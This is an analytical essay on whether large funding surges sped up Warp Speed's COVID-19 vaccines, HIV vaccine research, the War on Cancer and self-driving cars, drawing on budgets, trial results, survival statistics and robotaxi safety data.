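Warp Speed supported six vaccines that used three technologies. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues modeled the odds of success in August 2020. They assumed a 90% chance that any vaccine could work, a 60% chance that mRNA would, an 80% chance for the particular type of mRNA vaccine, and a 50% chance for each product already in phase 3. Multiplying these gives the leading mRNA vaccine a 21.6% chance of success. Backing two mRNA vaccines of the same type raised the chance of at least one success only to 32.4%, because they shared the first three risks. In the same model, a well-spread set of six candidates had a chance of about 75%.

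Both mRNA vaccines worked and finished first, so the other four did not make the first vaccine arrive sooner. They were insurance in case the mRNA vaccines failed, much like the uranium bomb in the Manhattan Project.

### Factories, and the doses that came late

Drug companies usually wait for approval before they pay for large-scale production. Warp Speed took on much of the financial risk of starting earlier by paying for factories while trials were running. AstraZeneca began commercial production in early summer 2020, during phase 2.

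Preparing a factory before a vaccine is approved can save no more than the time the preparation takes or the time left until approval, whichever is shorter. Ahuja and colleagues assume, based partly on industry estimates, a saving of six months for investments made early in 2020 and three months for investments in the leading vaccines later that year. Using the three-month figure, D'Souza and colleagues value the saving at $390 billion for the United States alone.

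Larger factories save time too. In an example from *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), doubling capacity cuts the time needed to vaccinate 70% of the world from 21 months to 10.5. These economists thought the United States should have spent over three times as much as it did, on 27 vaccine candidates. Some of them had publicly urged a much larger program in 2020, so they were not neutral judges of the program's size.

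Supply was the weaker part of the program. By January 31, 2021, about 45% of the time between the first vaccinations and the end-of-March deadline had passed, but Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, or 32% of the 200 million due. The gap was not alarming, because production normally starts slowly, but GAO found bottlenecks. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Trained staff were also scarce, and officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people for quality control.

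Some of the time the United States saved probably meant later vaccines for other countries. US and British contracts paid for new capacity dedicated to supplying those two countries, while the European Union, Canada and Japan relied on promises of "best efforts", according to the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *Why States should invest in vaccine capacity*. The European Union later sued AstraZeneca for delaying its deliveries while filling British orders.

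### When a vaccine would have come anyway

The dates of other vaccines help to show what would have happened without Warp Speed.

| Vaccine | First volunteer | Phase 3 began | First authorization | US development money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | April 23 | July 27 | December 2, Britain | No |
| Moderna | March 16 | July 27 | December 18, United States | Yes |
| AstraZeneca | April 23 | May 28, combined with phase 2 | December 30, Britain | Yes |
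| Sinopharm | April 12 | July 15 | July 22, China | No |
| Gamaleya (Sputnik V) | June 17 | September 7 | August 11, Russia | No |
| Sinovac | April 16 | July 21 | August 29, China | No |

The Chinese and Russian vaccines came first only because their governments did not wait for phase 3 results. Russia authorized Sputnik V almost four weeks before its phase 3 trial began.

Pfizer is the best evidence that the first vaccine did not depend on Warp Speed. It turned down American development money, although it accepted a $1.95 billion American order for 100 million doses in July 2020. Its partner BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government. Without the American order, Pfizer would probably still have finished in December 2020 or early in 2021. Moderna was much smaller and had less money, so its vaccine might have come several months later without Warp Speed. Warp Speed therefore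 probably saved two months at most on the first vaccine and three to six months on large-scale supply.

The worldwide emergency effort saved far more time, plausibly two to four years. If Pfizer had run its trials just as fast but faced ordinary reviews and ordinary waits between steps, its vaccine would have arrived around October 2022. With a phase 3 trial of normal length as well, it would have arrived in 2024 or later. Many of the changes that saved time, such as quicker decisions, cost little in themselves, but companies would have taken fewer risks without public money to cover their losses.

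### HIV, where the money found no vaccine

In 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but there is still no licensed vaccine. Governments, foundations and companies spent about $960 million on HIV vaccine research in 2007, and over $800 million in most years of the following decade. At that rate, two decades of work cost almost as much as Warp Speed's official budget of $18 billion.

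| Trial | Year of result | Volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDSVAX (two trials) | 2003 | 7,900 | No protection |
| Step | 2007 | 3,000 | No protection, and more infections among some vaccinated men |
| RV144 | 2009 | 16,000 | 31% fewer infections |
| HVTN 702 | 2020 | 5,400 | 129 infections with the vaccine, 123 with the placebo |
| Imbokodo | 2021 | 2,600 | 25% fewer infections, which could be chance |
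| Mosaico | 2023 | 3,900 | No protection |

HIV is much harder to vaccinate against. It mutates very quickly, hides its surface under a coat of sugars, and inserts its genes into human cells soon after infection. Most people recover from COVID-19, so researchers knew that the immune system could defeat that virus. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally, so vaccine designers have no successful immune response to copy.

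Johnson & Johnson's vaccines provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison between COVID-19 and HIV. The company used the same harmless carrier virus for its COVID-19 vaccine and for the HIV vaccines tested in the Imbokodo and Mosaico trials. Only the COVID-19 vaccine worked, and US regulators authorized it in February 2021.

HIV vaccine researchers also learned slowly from their trials. HVTN 702, which tested an adapted version of the RV144 vaccine, did not start until 2016 and failed in 2020, eleven years after RV144's promising result. More money might have shortened that gap or paid for work on other approaches in the meantime. HIV vaccine research never had a surge on Warp Speed's scale, so its record doesn't prove that one would have failed, but it suggests that Warp Speed succeeded in large part because its target virus was easier to vaccinate against.

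### The 100-day goal

In 2021 the leaders of the G7 countries welcomed a plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. A COVID-19 vaccine on that schedule would have arrived in April 2020, after about 2 million cases instead of almost 70 million, according to CEPI's *What will it take?*.

CEPI estimates that the best methods of 2020, all used together, could deliver a vaccine in 250 to 300 days. Cutting that to 100 days would take more than extra money during the emergency. Researchers would adapt a prototype vaccine against a related virus in about five weeks, test it for eight and get emergency approval in one. Eight weeks is too short to show that a vaccine prevents disease, so regulators would first approve it for people at high risk, based on the immune response it produces. This saves time by not waiting for proof of protection before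 the first approval, but less would be known about the vaccine when people first receive it.

The goal was tested in a real outbreak in 2026, when Bundibugyo ebolavirus, a species of Ebola with no licensed vaccine, spread through the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Researchers gave the first trial doses 80 days after the first reported case (Lurie and Kelland, 2026, *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*). This took more than twice as long in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Moderna was at least as fast in 2020, though it could build on more advanced work.

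No vaccine had been approved 100 days after an international emergency was declared, and CEPI needed another $128 million to stay on schedule. By September 13 there were over 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). By then, CEPI was backing five vaccine candidates. That month Ethiopia, Norway and Britain pledged $240 million toward CEPI's plan for 2027 to 2031.

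The United States has cut the kind of research that gave it a head start in 2020. In May 2025 its health department canceled $766 million in awards to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, and in August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. NIH also decided not to renew two large HIV vaccine programs when their grants ran out in 2026.

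The department put $500 million into vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses instead. Manufacturers have to grow the virus to make these vaccines, and GAO found that avoiding this step saved time in 2020. But the delay need not be long, since Sinopharm's inactivated vaccine reached its first volunteer eleven days before Pfizer's vaccine did.

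## Whether the War on Cancer brought its goal nearer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to find a cure for cancer, and called for the kind of concentrated effort "that split the atom and took man to the moon". That December he signed the National Cancer Act, which gave more money and independence to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the part of NIH that pays for most federal cancer research. People came to call the campaign the War on Cancer.

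### A cure by 1976

The campaign's main organizer was Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s. In December 1969, a group she had helped to form bought a full-page advertisement in the New York Times with the headline "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer". It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber thought the country lacked only the will, and money and planning on the scale of Apollo. The advertisement proposed trying to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

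In 1970 Congress unanimously passed a resolution for a national crusade to conquer cancer by 1976, as McKenzie records in *Federal Support of Cancer Research* (1971). Rettig notes in *Cancer Crusade* (1977) that nobody in Congress, at NCI or among scientists called this preposterous. A Senate panel led by the investment banker Benno Schmidt recommended raising NCI's budget from $230 million in 1971 to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. One of its members, the cancer specialist Joseph Burchenal, told ABC News that the situation had never been "quite so ready to pop", in a clip that Retro Report later used. Nixon was more careful than his allies, warning in his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971) of "a waiting period of unknown and possibly anguishing duration".

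### What scientists said was missing

Many scientists thought the campaign promised too much. Sol Spiegelman, who ran Columbia University's cancer research institute, compared an all-out effort to a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* reports that Schmidt himself made much the same point in 1995, recalling that researchers had not known what cancer was and had needed basic research before they could hope to cure it.

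The optimists had evidence in 1971 that the science was ready, but it was largely misleading. Researchers had found almost 100 viruses that caused cancer in animals, and Congress raised NCI's 1971 budget by about $50 million, mostly to look for viruses that did the same in people. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers.

NCI had already tried a smaller surge. In 1954 Congress gave it $3 million for chemotherapy, and three years later NCI was spending almost half its budget on testing thousands of chemicals. The program's first director predicted that a complete cure was "almost sure to follow". By the 1980s researchers had about thirty drugs, which worked especially well in children. The search found useful treatments before anyone understood the disease, much as Edison's tests had found a filament, but it did not find the predicted cure.

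### The money

The table shows the National Cancer Institute's yearly appropriations in 2024 dollars, adjusted with the US consumer price index. The unadjusted figures come from McKenzie for 1961 and 1971, and from the institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President's Budget, and Enacted Appropriations* for later years.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation, in millions of dollars | In billions of 2024 dollars |
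|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 111 | 1.2 |
| 1971 | 230 | 1.8 |
| 1977 | 815 | 4.2 |
| 1982 | 987 | 3.2 |
| 1990 | 1,664 | 4.0 |
| 1998 | 2,547 | 4.9 |
| 2003 | 4,622 | 7.9 |
| 2015 | 4,950 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 7,224 | 7.2 |

The National Cancer Institute's (NCI) buying power more than doubled between 1971 and 1977, then inflation cut it by about a quarter in five years. The budget did not reach the panel's $1 billion until 1980, when prices were more than twice as high as in 1970. The budget rose steeply again from 1998 to 2003, when Congress doubled the budget of NIH as a whole. NCI calculates that its buying power was 13% lower in 2023 than in 2003. Measured by consumer prices, the drop was only about 4%, because medical research costs have risen faster than other prices.

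Even in 1977, NCI received only about a tenth of what Apollo received in its best-funded year. The Cancer Letter's *Curing cancer or curbing immigration* (2025) puts spending since 1971 at about $322 billion, adjusted for inflation. That is slightly more than Apollo cost, but spread over 54 years. After the mid-1970s, the War on Cancer was a large, steady research program rather than a crash program.

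### Deaths and survival

The age-adjusted death rate, which removes the effect of an aging population, kept rising slowly until 1991. It had fallen 34% by 2023, according to Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues (2026) in *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the American Cancer Society's yearly report. They estimate that 4.8 million more Americans would have died of cancer if the rate had stayed at its peak. They still expect about 626,000 deaths in 2026.

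The rise in the cancer death rate before 1991 was due to lung cancer. Figures in CancerNetwork's *Overall US Cancer Mortality Rate Falls for the First Time* show that the total rate rose from 129.9 deaths per 100,000 people in 1970 to 135.0 in 1990, while the lung cancer rate rose from 28.4 to 41.4. The rate for all other cancers together therefore fell by about 8%, from 101.5 to 93.6, which means there was some progress while the campaign seemed to be failing.

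Survival has improved for most cancers, but by very different amounts. The table gives five-year relative survival, which compares patients' survival with that of similar people in the general population.

| Cancer | Diagnosed 1975–1977 | 1995–1997 | 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 49% | 63% | 70% |
| Prostate | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Breast (women) | 75% | 87% | 92% |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 47% | 56% | 74% |
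| Leukemia | 34% | 48% | 68% |
| Myeloma | 25% | 32% | 62% |
| Lung | 12% | 15% | 28% |
| Liver | 3% | 7% | 22% |
| Pancreas | 3% | 4% | 13% |
| Cervix | 69% | 73% | 68% |

Five-year survival rates can rise even if nobody lives longer. Earlier diagnosis starts the five years sooner, and screening finds slow-growing tumors that would never have done harm. This explains some of the gain in prostate cancer. In pancreatic cancer, scans now find more tumors of a less dangerous type, and survival for the common type is still only 8%. The gains in leukemia, lymphoma and myeloma are more convincing, because they come mostly from better treatment.

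### Smoking, screening and treatment

In *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, Goddard, Castle and colleagues used statistical models of five common cancers to compare actual deaths with the number expected without any advances. The National Cancer Institute's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024) gives the results for each cancer.

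| Cancer | Deaths prevented, 1975–2020 | Less smoking | Screening | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 98% | – | 2% |
| Breast | 1 million | – | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | – | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | – | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | – | Nearly all | Very little |
| All five | 5.94 million | About 57% | About 23% | About 20% |

This breakdown probably understates the effect of treatment on cancer as a whole. The five cancers cause less than half of cancer deaths, and the study leaves out leukemia, lymphoma and melanoma, where new drugs have made a large difference. Treatment has also improved recently. Siegel and colleagues cite an estimate that better survival among patients diagnosed at the same stage prevented nearly 174,000 deaths from 2010 to 2019.

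The largest gain came from people smoking less, and doctors already knew in 1971 that smoking caused cancer. The Senate panel reported that about 15% of cancer deaths would disappear if Americans stopped smoking. Smoking fell from 42% of adults in 1964 to 11% in 2023, but lung cancer deaths among men did not peak until 1990, because tumors take decades to develop. No research budget could have shortened that delay, though stronger action against smoking could have started the decline in deaths earlier.

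### The critics and the replies

John Bailar, a biostatistician at Harvard, made the best-known case against the campaign. Bailar and Smith (1986) argued that the age-adjusted death rate was the best single measure of progress, and concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer". They called the long effort to improve treatment a "qualified failure" (quoted in UChicago Medicine's *News from the cancer front*, 1997). They wanted research to shift toward prevention.

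Eleven years later, Bailar and Gornik (1997), in *Cancer Undefeated*, found that the cancer death rate was 6.0% higher in 1994 than in 1970, though it had fallen by 1% since 1991. The size of the rise depends on how analysts adjust for age. Bailar and Gornik weighted each age group by its share of the 1990 population. Weighting by the younger 1970 population, as NCI did at the time, gives a rise of 1.2%.

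Defenders replied that doctors had not yet put the latest research into practice, that more findings were on the way, and that a single rate for all cancers hid too much. The fall in the death rate since then supports their argument that results would take time. But prevention and screening account for four fifths of the deaths prevented from the five cancers Goddard and colleagues studied, so Bailar's advice to emphasize prevention has held up better than his pessimism.

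Another reply is that the money paid for discoveries that led to later drugs. In a statement published by the Cancer History Project, Frank Rauscher, who directed NCI from 1972 to 1976, said the identification of oncogenes might be one of the act's most important legacies. Oncogenes are genes that can drive cancer when altered or overactive. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues showed that a cancer gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal gene in the birds' own cells. Virus research had not found the cause of most human cancers, but it led scientists to look for causes in the cell's own genes.

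Some who make this case have an interest in it. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital whose board included Schmidt, writes that melanoma is now curable in more than half of patients even after it has spread, but Siegel and colleagues put five-year survival for such patients at 35%. The Cancer Letter traces nearly all of more than 100 cancer drugs to NCI funding, but that does not show when those drugs would have arrived with a smaller budget.

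### Forty-one years to one drug

Imatinib (sold as Gleevec), a drug for the blood cancer chronic myeloid leukemia, is among the clearest successes of this research. Five-year survival for the disease rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70%, and most patients can now expect a nearly normal lifespan, thanks to imatinib and similar drugs.

| Period | What researchers did | Whether money could have saved time |
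|---|---|---|
| 1960–1973 | Found an abnormal chromosome in patients' leukemia cells, then learned that two chromosomes had swapped pieces | Probably little, because they needed new methods of staining chromosomes |
| 1973–1985 | Identified the two genes that the swap joins together | Some, though the tools for isolating genes were still new |
| 1985–1990 | Showed that the joined gene causes leukemia in mice | Some, by having more laboratories try different methods |
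| 1990–1996 | Made a drug that blocks the gene's protein, and killed leukemia cells with it in the laboratory | Yes, by paying more chemists to test more compounds |
| 1996–1998 | Tested the drug's safety in animals and persuaded the manufacturer to start a human trial | Yes, because the company expected few customers |
| 1998–2001 | Tested it in patients and won US approval | Very little, since the final review took under three months |

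A crash program to develop the drug in 1971 would have had no target, because for the first 25 years nobody knew what the drug had to block. Approval came 16 years after scientists identified the joined gene, and extra money might have saved perhaps three to five of those years. Money for basic research could also have shortened the earlier period, but only by improving tools that scientists needed for many other purposes. For example, scientists first found one of the two genes in a virus that causes leukemia in mice.

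Chronic myeloid leukemia was also an unusually good target. A single fused gene drives the disease, so blocking one protein can control it for years. Most tumors have several harmful mutations and often become resistant to a drug that targets only one.

### Why there is no single date to bring forward

Cancer is nearly a hundred diseases, by Rettig's count, each with its own cause, treatment and rate of progress. Doctors can cure most testicular cancers, even some that have spread, but can do little for most patients with pancreatic cancer. Like energy research after the oil shocks, the campaign had no clear endpoint, since "curing cancer" could mean anything from finding one good drug to eliminating every type. To measure how much time the War on Cancer saved, analysts would need to estimate when each treatment would have arrived without it.

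Research would certainly have continued without the act. If NCI's budget had kept growing after 1971 at its average rate over the previous ten years, it would have reached about $2.3 billion (in 2024 dollars) in 1977 instead of $4.2 billion. The act nearly doubled NCI's budget for a time. It probably brought some discoveries forward by a few years, but the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

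Spiegelman was right that a cure by 1976 was impossible, and the readiness view explains that failure well. But readiness depended partly on money. Research that NCI funded in the 1970s and 1980s helped identify targets for drugs that companies developed in the 1990s and later.

### The Cancer Moonshot and the budget fights of 2025 and 2026

American presidents have kept comparing cancer research with Apollo. In January 2016 Barack Obama announced a "moonshot" to make America "the country that cures cancer once and for all", words that Aberlin's *Shooting for the Moon* sets beside Nixon's. Congress gave the Cancer Moonshot $1.8 billion from 2017 to 2023, about 4% of NCI's budget in those years. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, repeated Spiegelman's objection, saying that NASA had the physics it needed for Apollo but cancer researchers still lacked some of the basic science.

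Joe Biden relaunched the Moonshot in 2022 with a measurable goal, to cut the cancer death rate by at least half by 2047. That requires an average fall of about 2.7% a year for 25 years, nearly twice as fast as the 1.5% a year since 2001. At that slower pace, the rate would be only about 32% lower by 2047.

For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $4.5 billion for NCI, 37% less than it received in 2025. Congress instead approved $7.35 billion, an increase of almost 2%, and the administration's request for 2027 is about the same. The total NIH budget for 2026 is still 10.3% below its 2003 peak after adjusting for inflation, according to *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (Sekar and Angert, 2026).

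The 1971 act lets NCI's director send the president a separate estimate of how much money the institute could use. Congress provided 91% of the estimate in 1978 and 64% of the $11.5 billion estimate in 2026.

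## Why self-driving cars came later than their funders expected

The goal of building self-driving cars was clearer than that of the War on Cancer, and private companies paid for most of the surge. The field's early progress came from government prizes. In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a roughly 140-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went farthest, getting stuck after 7.4 miles.

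DARPA held a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles, and five vehicles finished. Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 six vehicles finished the Urban Challenge, a course of about 60 miles on a closed air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and share the streets with other cars. In 2009 Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for its own self-driving project, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

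### The promised dates

After such quick progress, many executives expected a public service within a few years.

| Company and year | Promise or plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people riding within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Nissan, 2013 | Affordable self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | None on sale by then |
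| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced robotaxi without a steering wheel by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Uber, 2016 | 75,000 self-driving cars by 2019, in an internal plan | A test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Uber sold the business in 2020 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota in 2021 |
| GM's Cruise, 2017 | Large-scale robotaxi service in 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; GM stopped funding robotaxis in 2024 |
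| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis by about 2022 | About 4,000 vehicles of all kinds in October 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First rides, with supervisors, in June 2025 |

Google came closest, taking eight years instead of five. Its overrun of 60% was half the average in the survey of business software that McConnell cited. Waymo's forecast for the size of its fleet was much further off. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. That is about five years later than it once hoped.

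### What companies spent, and who quit

Companies rarely publish what they spend on self-driving cars, so the available figures measure different things.

| Company | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009–2015 | $1.1 billion | Spending, from a court filing |
| Waymo, 2020–2026 | About $27 billion, plus a $5 billion loan | Money raised, some of it from its parent company, Alphabet |
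| GM's Cruise, 2016–2024 | Over $10 billion | Spending, according to GM |
| Apple, 2014–2024 | Over $10 billion | Press reports; Apple never sold a car |
| Uber, 2015–2020 | About $2.5 billion | Press reports |
| Argo AI | $2.7 billion | Ford's accounting loss; leaves out Volkswagen's |
| Zoox, 2020 | $1.2 billion | Amazon's purchase price; leaves out later spending |

More than half of Waymo's money came in 2026. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports a $16 billion funding round in February and a $5 billion loan in October.

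The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investment in the whole self-driving industry between August 2014 and June 2017. That total includes the $15.3 billion that Intel agreed to pay for Mobileye, which mostly made driver-assistance systems. The purchase price of a company also goes to its shareholders, and much of that money never paid for research. Bloomberg Businessweek put the total at about $100 billion by 2022, using estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey. Both totals are rough guides to how excited investors were, but they don't measure research effort.

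Uber, Lyft, Ford, Apple and GM all gave up on building their own robotaxis between 2020 and 2024. GM had the most to lose, because its subsidiary Cruise already had paying customers. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped funding Cruise 14 months after the accident.

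### Rare events

A car that can handle ordinary traffic will still occasionally meet a flooded road, a fallen ladder or a police officer waving drivers through a red light. In 2017 Waymo's test drivers in California took over from the software about once every 5,600 miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on the city streets where it operates is about one injury-causing crash every 265,000 miles. Most of the takeovers would not have led to an injury, but engineers had to make dangerous mistakes extremely rare before they could remove the driver.

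The rarer a problem is, the longer it takes to find. A test fleet that drives a million miles a year will meet a problem that occurs once every ten million miles about once a decade. Ten times as many cars would meet it about once a year, so money helps, but each further improvement needs a bigger fleet or a longer wait. Simulation helps too, though engineers can only simulate situations they have recorded or thought of. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving research from 2017 to 2022, uses the term "march of nines" for this kind of progress, in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%.

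### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Suppose human drivers have r deaths per mile, and a self-driving car that is just as dangerous drives n miles. The chance that it has no deaths is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that a car with a clean record is safer than that, researchers need this chance to be 5% or less, which requires

n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organization RAND, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Given the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars, because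 researchers can't tell two similar rates apart until many deaths have occurred.

Less serious crashes are much more common, so it takes less time to collect enough data on them. The next table applies the same formula to these crashes, using Waymo's estimates of human crash rates on the city streets where it drives.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single case |
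|---|---|---|
| Death (all US roads) | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the first figure. But the formula assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. One such crash happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. A single death raises the distance needed to 435 million miles, regardless of who was at fault. The evidence on serious injuries is already strong, since Waymo's figures imply three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

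The need to prove safety did not delay the first service much. When Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix, it had reported only about 65,000 miles there with nobody at the wheel. It started with a small fleet in an easy area and gathered evidence as it grew. More cars can gather miles faster, so this step is not strictly serial. But a company has to make its cars fairly safe before it can put thousands on the road, and a major software change makes the earlier miles less informative.

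### Rules and maps

Regulation did not cause most of the missed dates. Arizona explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside in March 2018, and Waymo still took until October 2020 to open its driverless service there to everyone.

It mattered much more for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Waymo adds its equipment to ordinary cars, while Zoox builds a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals, which did not meet federal vehicle standards. Regulators let Zoox demonstrate the shuttle on public roads in August 2025 but did not let it charge fares until July 2026, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). The July exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and Zoox still needs approval from individual states. Also that July, the head of the federal road safety agency complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting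 in the way of police and other emergency workers.

Companies also have to prepare each new city. Waymo planned to map the streets and test its cars with specialist drivers before launching in Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). This preparation takes time in each city, but a company with enough staff can prepare many cities at once. Waymo operated in six US metropolitan areas in February 2026 and in 15 cities by the end of October. In one week that month, it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

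### Driverless services in late 2026

People in many American and Chinese cities can now hail a driverless car. Waymo's rides grew from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and Waymo reported more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. In October the company opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, as it announced in *From the road* (2026).

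Growth has slowed in California, Waymo's largest market. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to show that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, a record but only 8% above the previous peak in April. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its cars drove nearly half of their California miles that quarter without a passenger, and remote staff helped them about four times per 100 rides.

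Tesla started later and is growing quickly from a much smaller base. Its first robotaxis, in June 2025, carried supervisors. By August 2026 the cars in Austin seemed to be running without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In their best week by late October, Tesla's cars drove 558,000 driverless miles, while Waymo's had averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). On December 2 Tesla announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, which may include miles with a supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). The fleet had over 1,300 cars, mostly in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states.

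Zoox's shuttles had carried more than half a million people by July 2026, all for free (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Zoox planned to start charging in Las Vegas that August.

In China, the internet company Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, as many as Waymo had given that April. Its rival Pony.ai had nearly 1,000 robotaxis by November 2025, and WeRide runs driverless services in China and the Middle East.

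Waymo has by far the most detailed safety record. Compared with human drivers on similar streets, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer with any injury. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but outsiders can check them because it must report its crashes to federal regulators. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found a smaller benefit. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, though its rate in Austin was higher than theirs, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two results may differ because Waymo had driven very little there before 2025. Tesla is still short of the 14 million miles needed for even a basic comparison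 on serious injuries.

The business is probably still losing a lot of money. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller companies, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million.

### Whether the surge saved time

If money were the main limit, companies that started during the boom should have taken much less time than Google. The starting dates below are approximate, and the services differed in size.

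| Company | Work began | Driverless rides open to the public | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (Google) | 2009 | 2020 | 11 |
| Cruise | 2013 | 2022 | 9 |
| Baidu | 2013 | 2022 | 9 |
| Zoox | 2014 | 2025 | 11 |
| Tesla | 2016 | 2026 | 10 |
| Pony.ai | 2016 | 2023 | 7 |

Most of the successful companies in the table needed nine to eleven years, even though the later ones could hire experienced engineers and buy better sensors and chips. This fits the view that some of the work cannot be hurried. It also suggests that several companies quit too early to learn whether their approach worked. Uber gave up after less than six years and Argo AI after about six, which is less time than any company in the table took to succeed. Pony.ai succeeded in seven years, so the work does not always take a decade, though local governments that wanted robotaxis may have helped.

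The $100 billion was also split among rival companies that kept their software and data secret, so each had to collect its own driving data and map the same streets. Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets in 2017. Many of the companies also combined laser sensors with detailed maps, so a weakness in one company's system was likely to affect the others, and trying them in parallel gave less protection against failure. Tesla, which relied on cameras, was the main exception.

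Haste sometimes caused delays as well. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018 detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. After the crash, the company stopped testing on public roads for nine months.

The readiness view explains why the early prizes misled people. The cars of 2007 were working prototypes, which usually suggest that a technology is ready for a crash program. But a car could win a race by succeeding once, over a few hours, while a taxi service has to succeed millions of times. The cars also lacked a reliable way to recognize what was around them. The best method came from outside the field in 2012, when neural networks became much better at recognizing images. Waymo later said that working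 with Google's neural network researchers had cut its pedestrian detection errors a hundredfold within months. Spending more on cars in 2008 would probably not have produced that advance, but every company could use it by the time the boom began after 2015.

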